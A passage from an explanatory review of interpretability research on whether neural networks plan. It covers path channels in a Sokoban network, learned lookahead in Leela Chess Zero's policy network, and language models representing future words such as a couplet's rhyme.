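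The decline after 16 steps is some evidence against the idea that thinking time simply allows a longer search, because a program that keeps the best solution it has found doesn't get worse when it runs longer. But the network never had to stand still for long during training, so a long pause may put its memory into states that didn't occur in training. It could therefore be searching and still get worse after a long pause.

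### Reading and steering the plan

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC for 250 million steps and looked inside it for evidence that it met their three requirements for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting under their influence.

The researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either could also predict that this would never happen. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square.

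These probes did far better than the baseline probes, which read the raw contents of the board. When both kinds could also read the neighbouring squares, the baseline improved considerably while the others hardly changed, so the network apparently stores each square's future at the square itself. But the baseline is easy to beat, because nobody could tell where a box will go from one square, or even nine. The comparison shows that the network combined information from elsewhere on the board, but not that it did so by looking ahead.

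The evidence for plans is much clearer when we combine the predictions for all the squares. They form connected routes from boxes to targets, occasionally with a step missing. Several routes grow at once with each tick, some forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. Over five thinking steps (15 ticks), the decoded plan matched the player's later moves increasingly well.

Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. In one, the network forms an obvious route, which is blocked, and replaces it with a longer one that works. In another, it changes which target it will push a box to. They also show it forming plans in levels where walls appear and disappear, much like the delivery robot's closed corridor. These examples establish that plans change before the player carries them out, but not why. The network may have predicted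 that the old route would fail, or information about a wall may have arrived late and strengthened one habit over another.

The steering experiments are the strongest part of the paper. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, which the network normally solves by the short route. At each square on the short route they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations:

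g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of activations for that square and w is the list of coefficients that the probe uses for "never". They also added the right direction of travel at the start of the long route, and left the rest of that route alone. An edit succeeded only if the player then solved the whole level by the long way round.

When the two routes were for the player, the edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When the routes were for a box, the edits succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of cases in the three layers. Edits of the same size in random directions worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, with wide variation, and 4% of the time for box routes in the last layer. After a successful edit, the probes showed a new plan along the long route, including unedited squares. Filling in those squares would not help a network that only read its next move from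 the edited ones.

These levels may have been too simple. Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar pair of probes to make single-step edits on difficult levels. Edits to the box's direction worked 49% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when a change to any of the three other directions counted as a success. Edits to the player's direction nearly always failed, compared with success rates of 90% and more in the simpler levels. This is probably because the player's own route matters only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels that Bush and colleagues designed for steering the player, it had to walk to another part of the board before it could push anything.

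AI agents have partially replicated the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a trained network to a group of language-model agents with no internet access and asked them whether it formed plans. The agents recovered 76% of the findings on average. They did better at probing than at interventions, and they did not find that plans grow from both ends. This is only weak independent support, because Chung is an author of both papers and the language models may have seen the earlier paper in training.

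### How the network builds a route

Researchers design probes, and the network might store its plan in a quite different form from the one a probe looks for. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network as the 2024 paper and found that it stores much of the plan in individual channels that can be read without a probe. In a "push right" channel, for instance, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

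In a manual inspection of all 96 channels, 59 were classified as path channels. Of these, 20 represent the routes of boxes, 10 represent the route of the player and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 mark targets and other objects, pick out the next move or have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This division is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because a long-term channel can store the later push until the player has made the earlier one.

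The plan begins with the picture of the board. Certain weights activate the path channels next to boxes and targets, producing short pieces of route. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen the pieces. If a square in the "push right" channel is active, one kind of kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box will be after the push, and another kind activates the square to the left, where the box must have come from. The kernels that allow turns, by connecting one direction to another, are weaker, so the network tends to continue in a straight line until something stops it.

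Suppose, for example, that a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 through 5. The board activates squares 1 and 5 at the start. The next update extends the route to squares 2 and 4, and the following update fills in square 3, where the two pieces meet. The network now has a plan of five pushes, although the player hasn't moved.

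A simplified equation for one row of the board covers the main steps. It leaves out turns, the separate layers and the details of the network's memory:

R′(x) = f( a·R(x) + b·R(x − 1) + c·R(x + 1) − d·D(x) + e(x) ).

R(x) is the activation of the "push right" channel at square x, R′(x) is its value after the update, and D(x) is the activation of the "push down" channel at the same square. The board contributes e(x), which is positive beside boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. The weights a, b, c and d are positive, and the function f keeps the result within bounds. The term with b extends routes forwards from boxes, and the term with c extends them backwards from targets.

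The same two terms also remove bad routes. When a route runs into a wall, e(x) makes the activation there negative, and the extension kernels pass the negative value back along the route. The last steps fade, and an alternative from an earlier junction can grow in their place. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target went up a passage, turned and hit a wall. The negative values spread back, a branch from an earlier junction replaced the blocked one, and the new route joined the one coming from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the wall to positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

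They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade beside a negative value. Making the value positive preserved that part of the plan in 85% of cases for the long-term channels and 49% for the short-term ones. The lower figure is understandable because short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, including competition between directions.

The term with d in the equation represents that competition. A box can't go right and down at once, so at any square the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this winner-takes-all mechanism in a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes were present at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections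 between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Once the network has a route for a box, it still has to move the player. The player has to stand behind a box to push it, so the player's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and also extend a path from the player to the box. Another set of channels picks out the direction stored at the player's square and spreads it over the whole board, and the final part of the network turns that direction into a move.

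### Testing the account of the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues could have read this explanation into the channels, so they tested it in several ways. To see which channels hold information over time, they erased a channel's previous values and let the network recompute them from the current board. This removes the channel's memory but still lets it process the current board. Erasing the previous values of the 59 path channels cut the success rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which still cut the success rate by 41.3%.

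They then edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the player take a different action from the one it was about to take. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, with the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player route channels together | 88.1% |
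| Box route channels | 86.3% |
| Player route channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Player direction, through a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels sit just before the output and a purely reactive network would need something like them. The 86.3% for box routes matters more. It is only slightly better than the probe's 82.5%, but the researchers got it by changing values whose meaning they could state in advance. The scores measure only the next action, so the evidence that the network uses the later parts of a route comes from elsewhere, mainly the steering experiments and the erased memories.

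The network had trained only on small boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they reached the other end. If the extension kernels build the routes, strengthening them should make the routes longer. This prediction held when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2. With a simplified output stage that can handle larger boards, the original network solved a zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares, and the strengthened one solved it up to 25 × 25. This would be hard to explain if the network had only stored responses to familiar arrangements. Much stronger weights made the activations chaotic.

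Four other networks trained from different random starting points developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of competition. So the mechanism isn't specific to one training run, but it may depend on the DRC's design, in which each part of the memory corresponds to a square of the board and neighbouring squares share information directly.

### Is this search?

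In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search. Their definition requires a search to select the plan with the highest predicted value. They saw the network revise its plans, but didn't find rival plans present at the same time or anything that chose between them.

They also used a probe to look for the values of plans. A probe that read the whole board predicted the network's estimate of future reward almost perfectly, but one that read only the average over all squares did nearly as well. Both were probably just counting the squares the player was going to visit, since each step carries the same penalty. Probes on single squares did worse and showed no sign of separate values for separate plans. The comparison with A* also showed no clear connection, though the paper noted that the network might be searching with a different heuristic.

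In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found rival routes active together, a process that removes routes that run into obstacles, and connections that select one of those that remain. They had missed these earlier in the same network because they had used probes, which mix the path channels with others that only correlate with the plan. Whatever we call the process, the earlier failure to find competing plans is no longer evidence against search.

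The weak correlation with A* is about what we should expect from a parallel search. A* examines positions one after another, so its work grows with the number of positions it considers. The network extends routes all over the board at once, so its time should depend more on how long the routes are. This fits the observation that levels which needed more thinking time had longer solutions.

The remaining disagreement is largely about evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given situation. Targets raise the activations that lead to them, obstacles lower those that lead into them, and the strongest activation determines what happens. (They also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally.)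 But the activations only partly resemble a value function. Every step reduces the reward, so a value function would give a longer route a lower value, whereas these activations are not lower for longer routes.

In one experiment, researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because it arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour routes that connect early, which are normally the short ones because routes grow one square at a time.

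Under the strict definition from 2024, this probably isn't search, because the network doesn't predict the total reward of each plan and pick the highest. But that definition also excludes ordinary algorithms such as breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the starting point one step at a time and returns the first path that reaches the goal. It doesn't value and compare paths, because when all steps count equally, the first path it finds is also the shortest. Computer scientists call this search, and they have a version that works from both the start and the goal.

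It seems right to say that the network searches for box routes, in a broader sense that doesn't require a total value for each plan. It represents pushes that the player hasn't made, drops the ones that would fail, and only then acts. That is close to what we mean by evaluating options before choosing, even if the evaluation is crude. A critic might reply that water poured into a maze also finds the shortest way out, and nobody thinks the water is searching. But the water has to flow down the dead ends, while the network can reject a push without the player making it.

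This also bears on whether the network's lookahead is compiled. Training has stored in the weights how a push moves a box and which squares block it. These are parts of a transition model, which a forward searcher also has to store. But the network builds the route for a particular level in its activations after it is given the board, rather than storing it in the weights. A table or a rule of thumb for the next move wouldn't build a route.

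The case for planning is much weaker for the parts of Sokoban that make it hard. The four boxes get in each other's way, so the player has to choose which box to move first and which target each should go to. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. They also report that moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network picks for no apparent reason. In one simple level from their 2024 paper, the network never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target. A system that predicted the state of the whole board after its pushes should detect that the target was already full. The network may well be planning each box's route while relying on learned heuristics for the order in which to move the boxes.

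## The chess network: lookahead inside a policy trained to imitate search

The Sokoban network learned from reward alone, whereas the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, learns to predict the results of a search that runs outside the network. It can then play strong chess with the search switched off. It is the clearest case of compiled lookahead, because the move preferences it learns all came from a search. But the network may still look ahead on its own each time it chooses a move.

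### Training on search results

Leela's network takes in a chess position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. During training games, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. According to Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, each round of the search starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest total of

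Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the policy's probability for move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried that move, and N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value of the positions the move has led to, and c sets the weight of the second term. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes the result in the average for each move that led there.

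Suppose a position has only two legal moves, a quiet move and a sacrifice, and the policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. After nine rounds, the search has tried the quiet move eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and the sacrifice once, with a value of 0.6. If c is 1.5, the quiet move scores 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.55. The sacrifice scores 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.825, so the search tries it again.

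If the sacrifice goes on leading to good positions, it may end up with 80 of the first 100 tries. The shares of 20% and 80% then become the training target, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

L = −Σ (N(a)/N) · ln P(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves. L is 1.86 for the old policy and reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the policy matches the target. Over many positions, the policy learns to predict which moves a search would favour.

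*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the search's skill a network can absorb in this way. Its 191-million-parameter network learned from games in which the search examined 600 positions per move. It chose each move in a single pass and reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament between programs that don't search. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's evaluations, reached 2299. It needed about 56 times as much computation per move as the *Chessformer* network because it runs once for every legal move. Ratings from this tournament aren't comparable with the one Ruoss and colleagues' network earned online against humans.

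Training of this kind doesn't determine how the network arrives at its probabilities. Like the scores for goal-directedness, L depends on the network only through its policy, so learned patterns and an internal search can get the same loss. The network can't repeat the external search in a single pass. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on chess puzzles with its training settings, it typically made more than 800 visits before it stopped, and each new position took a full run of the network. The network they studied has only 15 layers, though these could still carry out some shorter form of lookahead.

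Good play in unfamiliar positions doesn't show that a network looks ahead. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess network with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unusual puzzles, but it played worse than programs that search explicitly in variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. General rules of thumb could produce these results, as they could the Sokoban network's success on new levels.

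### Choosing positions that need lookahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the first evidence of lookahead inside Leela's network. They used a 15-layer version, which its developers had trained on search results from an earlier Leela network, and ran it without Leela's external search.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They count every turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second. In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

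Many such puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. Jenner and colleagues removed these by using a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, and discarding every puzzle in which it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle probably doesn't represent its solution. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which made the third move more predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

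This selection makes sense for showing that lookahead exists, but it does not establish how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. It also favours puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Most of the effects that Jenner and colleagues found were weaker when the two squares differed.

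### Patching the square of a later move

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The final probability of a move depends directly on only two of these lists, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves in the lists for those moves' squares. For each puzzle, they tested this by patching in activations from a second position.

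They generated a few hundred altered versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those in which the full network's probability for the correct move fell below 10% while the small network's probability for it hardly changed. They also dropped alterations that clearly improved the player's position, because these often created an even better move. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least. The original and altered positions therefore differ in some detail that greatly affects the full network's probability for the correct move but has little effect on the small network's.

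The experimenters then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The contrast is impressive because the comparison uses the most influential of the 61 squares in each puzzle.

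The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target mattered most near the end. We would expect this order if the network works out a later move and then uses it to choose the first one. But the third move's target is often a square where a piece could give checkmate or win material. A network might recognise such a square from the current position, without following the moves that lead there. Knowing what the network does with the information on that square helps distinguish these two explanations.

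### Bringing information back from later moves

An attention head is a component that moves information between squares. It has a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per position. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, the 12th head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's, where it is needed to choose the first move.

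They then set that single weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This is a strikingly large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. But in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so this head is only part of the explanation.

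Another experiment tested the role of the third move's consequences. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose weights match how a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square. They left the connection with the rook's starting square intact, so the network could still process the move itself but not what the rook would do next. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

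This is the best evidence in the paper that the network uses the consequences of future moves, because the rook isn't on that square in the current position. It also suggests that the network encodes part of a transition model in heads that follow the rules for moving each piece.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to identify the third move's target square. They gave it the first move's target square t and had it score every square y:

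score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c.

Here h_y and h_t are the network's activations for the two squares, and U, V and c are numbers the probe learns. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of new puzzles. The same kind of probe got only 15% when trained on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe can't be working out the answer by itself. But a trained network also represents many useful features of the current position that a random one doesn't, so the probe result needs support from the interventions.

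Jenner and colleagues don't fully explain how the lookahead works, and they acknowledge that they studied only one line of play per puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares that line with others, so their results are evidence of lookahead but not of search.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used the same network and similar methods to test for lookahead to later moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the network's choice of move in most groups of puzzles. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, Cruz selected about 2,200 longer puzzles with a looser filter. Patching had only a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore a generous description of the network's lookahead, and the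 evidence for five is much better.

The results depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the player then moved somewhere else. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head was especially important. The head they had identified was also more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in the rest.

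A pattern that mattered for moves one to three often also mattered for moves three to five. This could mean that the network reuses a general method at each step, much as the Sokoban network extends a route square by square, or that it recognises a few common tactical patterns wherever they occur. Cruz says the study can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

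To investigate alternative lines, Cruz selected positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each later move in both lines at least 70%. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and several other conditions, and the groups Cruz plotted contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. Patching the first square of one line consistently made the other line's first move more likely. Patching the square of a line's third move often had the same effect.

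These results suggest that the network represents two possible futures in one pass and that both affect its output. They are weaker evidence that it compares those futures. The probabilities of all the moves add up to one, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. Suppose two moves have equal scores and probabilities of 50%. If patching lowers the second move's score by 1, the first move's probability rises to 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, even though its own score hasn't changed. To show comparison, an experimenter would have to find that the score of one line depends on how well the other turns out, or that the scores follow the predicted outcomes of the lines.

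Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found little interaction between a newer Leela network's computations for rival moves. They replaced the network's components with simpler approximations that divide the computation into features, such as one that responds to squares an enemy rook defends. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the two lists shared only about 13 features, or 7.05% of the combined list. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move.

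The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and choose between them near the end of its computation. Its design encourages this, because each move's final score is computed from the squares the move starts and ends on. Choosing the highest of several separately computed scores could count as a simple search if each score reflects where its move would lead. Nobody has yet shown that the scores do this across a broad range of positions.

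### Correct moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved, so they couldn't show what happens when lookahead favors one move and the network plays another. Sandmann and colleagues, who revised their paper in November 2026, studied these failures in the same network. They switched off every layer after a given one and passed that layer's activations straight to the part of the network that produces the policy. This showed which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there.

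The policies they read out from deeper layers played better. In a tournament between the policies, the rating rose from 351 for the processed input to 1670 for the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. But on some puzzles, a middle layer's policy favored the winning move and the final output didn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, the network could finish the line after the correct first move, giving the player's later moves more than 50% probability.

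The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. Comparing those two values would nearly always have corrected the error, so the policy evidently doesn't make that comparison reliably.

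Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles. The third move's target square still had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and cutting the attention weight that brings its information back still lowered the log odds of the correct move. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their patching criterion, lookahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

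The middle layers could have found the right moves by luck, since they tend to favour aggressive moves and 76.9% of the correct first moves gave check. One experiment tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which lookahead was present and the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Cutting the single weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 weights were cut instead. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Lookahead was therefore necessary for a good share of these correct answers, perhaps a larger share than the figures suggest, since the information may also travel by other routes. In the remaining cases, simpler preferences may have been enough.

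Another possibility is that the network exactly reproduced its training target, which came from a search rather than a list of puzzle solutions. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the training search on each puzzle and compared its result with the network's probabilities.

| Probability of the correct move | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer but one (median) | 46.9% | 26.2% |
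| Final output (median) | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Training target from search (mean) | 95.3% | 93.1% |

The search would have given the network the correct move to imitate in nearly all the forgotten puzzles. The final layer shifted the output away from that move in these puzzles, but towards it in the solved ones. The forgotten positions probably never occurred in training, so the network's output depended on what it had learned from other positions.

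### Steering against safe play

To find out which preferences were responsible, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which score features of a position such as king safety and threats. For each feature c, they calculated how much a layer's policy would change it on average:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)],

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

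The researchers then identified a change in the activations that would make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and applied it at the second-to-last layer. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the solution rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose this setting. Random changes to the activations helped much less.

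This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play causes many of the errors, but it is less clear that the recovered moves came from lookahead. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change must do more than recover answers the network had already found. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct first move was a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and any push towards aggressive play will favour such moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that this association accounts for only part of the improvement.

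Lin and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a different capture a higher one. When the researchers switched off a feature that detected a White pawn with no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the original low probability to an excessive weight on defence.

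### Whether lookahead decides the move

The forgotten puzzles show that an algorithm can be present in a network and affect its probabilities without deciding its move. In one of them, cutting the attention weight that brings back information about the third move lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This drop of 1.79 in log odds is close to the average of 1.88 that Jenner and colleagues got by patching, yet the network would have played a move other than the correct one with or without the cut. A large effect on log odds shows that the network uses a piece of information, but to show that the information decides the choice, an experimenter has to check whether the chosen move changes, and in what proportion of positions.

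In many of these puzzles, the network had represented the forced checkmate but preferred another move. In a behavioural test, which looks only at the moves played, this could look like evidence that the network can't look two moves ahead. Failing a test of lookahead may therefore mean that another preference was stronger.

The final layer improves the network's play overall. The second-to-last layer would have got only 76.7% of the solved puzzles right, and the full network is far stronger in complete games. Most good chess moves aren't sacrifices, so a preference for safe moves usually helps, but the network applies it even in the rare positions where the winning move looks reckless.

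The external search corrects most of these mistakes. When Leela could examine only eight positions before choosing, it found the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With 2,048 positions, it found 99.1%. The search starts from the same biased policy, but it plays out the sacrifice, evaluates the positions that follow and explores the move further if they turn out well. Leela's network can use information about a later move to choose its first, but unlike the search, it doesn't reliably revise its initial preference based on the result.

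## Language models: planning a word before writing it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network processes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The program around it then picks one and adds it to the text. Planning is still possible under this arrangement. Leela's network also outputs only one move at a time, yet its activations contain information about later moves. A language model has the further advantage that it keeps the activations it computed for every earlier token, and its attention heads can read them whenever it writes a new one. It could therefore select a word early, store it in the activations at one position in the text, and write the intervening words so that they lead to it.

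### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training gives a model some reason to prepare for later tokens. Let ℓ_j be its prediction error at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

When j is greater than i, the term favours computations at position i that reduce a later error. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called computations that are useless at the current position but help later "pre-caching". They contrasted this with "breadcrumbs", where the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of it also happens to be useful later.

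To measure the difference, they trained some networks "myopically", leaving out every term in which j is greater than i. In one artificial task, a network read a series of random numbers and occasionally had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. An ordinary network learned to compute each sine as the number arrived, before the input indicated whether the sum would be needed. In one version of the task, the ordinary network's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

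The result was different on ordinary text, where a small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Reading the earlier text reduced the error by 2.05, and about 94% of that benefit remained without pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training was larger in bigger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues tested. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Information about the next few tokens came more from features useful for the current prediction than from pre-cached features, which the paper takes as evidence against implicit planning.

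That conclusion is too strong, because a plan can be useful immediately. If a model is going to write "accountant", it must write "an" rather than "a" before it, so a representation of the noun helps with the next token and would count as a breadcrumb. Conversely, a stored sine is pre-cached but isn't a plan, since it doesn't encode anything the network will do. Later researchers have therefore looked for representations of particular future words and changed them to see what happens to the words in between.

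### The rhyming couplet

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because its last word has to rhyme with the first line and also make sense in the second. A writer who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

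Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces part of the model's computation with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers label each one by looking at texts that activate it. When they traced which features had led to "rabbit", they found an important group at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

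Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The edit also removed the comparison "like a". In the original run, the "rabbit" features had helped to activate features for comparisons when the model chose the word "like", so the represented ending had influenced a word several places before it.

In another experiment, they suppressed both candidate words and strengthened a feature for "green", making the edit at one token at a time. The edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

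These injections are better evidence than the suppressions. Removing a feature could disrupt the line in many ways, but nothing in the moonlight poem calls for "green", and the model still wrote a sensible line leading to it. However, one of the successful "rabbit" lines that the researchers print ends in "hare", so the feature may encode the animal more than the word. They also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have improvised the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

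Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions, and shifted the model's own activation in the direction of the difference. In one run, the model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

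The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The descriptions can also contain false details, so the edit matters more than their text. The result confirms that a larger model also represents the ending at the line break, but only for one couplet, which is now well known.

### Two sets of criteria

The couplet experiment was a case study, and other researchers have since turned it into general criteria. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) requires future-token encoding and precursor influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires forward planning and backward planning.

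| | Nainani and colleagues | *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Future-token encoding: the feature's direct effect on the output ranks a later token among its top few | The model represents a particular future word or concept |
| Effect on the target | Precursor influence: suppressing the feature removes the target from the text | Forward planning: the representation causes the target to appear, after at least one other token |
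| Effect on earlier words | Precursor influence also requires a change in the next token and in at least one more token before the target | Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write words that prepare for the target |

The criteria all require an early representation to affect both the target word (forward planning) and the words leading up to it (backward planning). For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" in between anyway, so the representation isn't used for backward planning.

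Precursor influence is easier to measure, since a program can compare the text before and after an edit. But it doesn't require the earlier words to suit the target. If an edit makes the model change the subject, the next words change and the target disappears, even if the feature never encoded a plan. Nainani and colleagues label a case "can't say" when the edited text is nonsense, but a fluent change of subject would still meet the criterion. Backward planning excludes such cases, but it requires judging whether the earlier words prepare for the target.

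### "An accountant"

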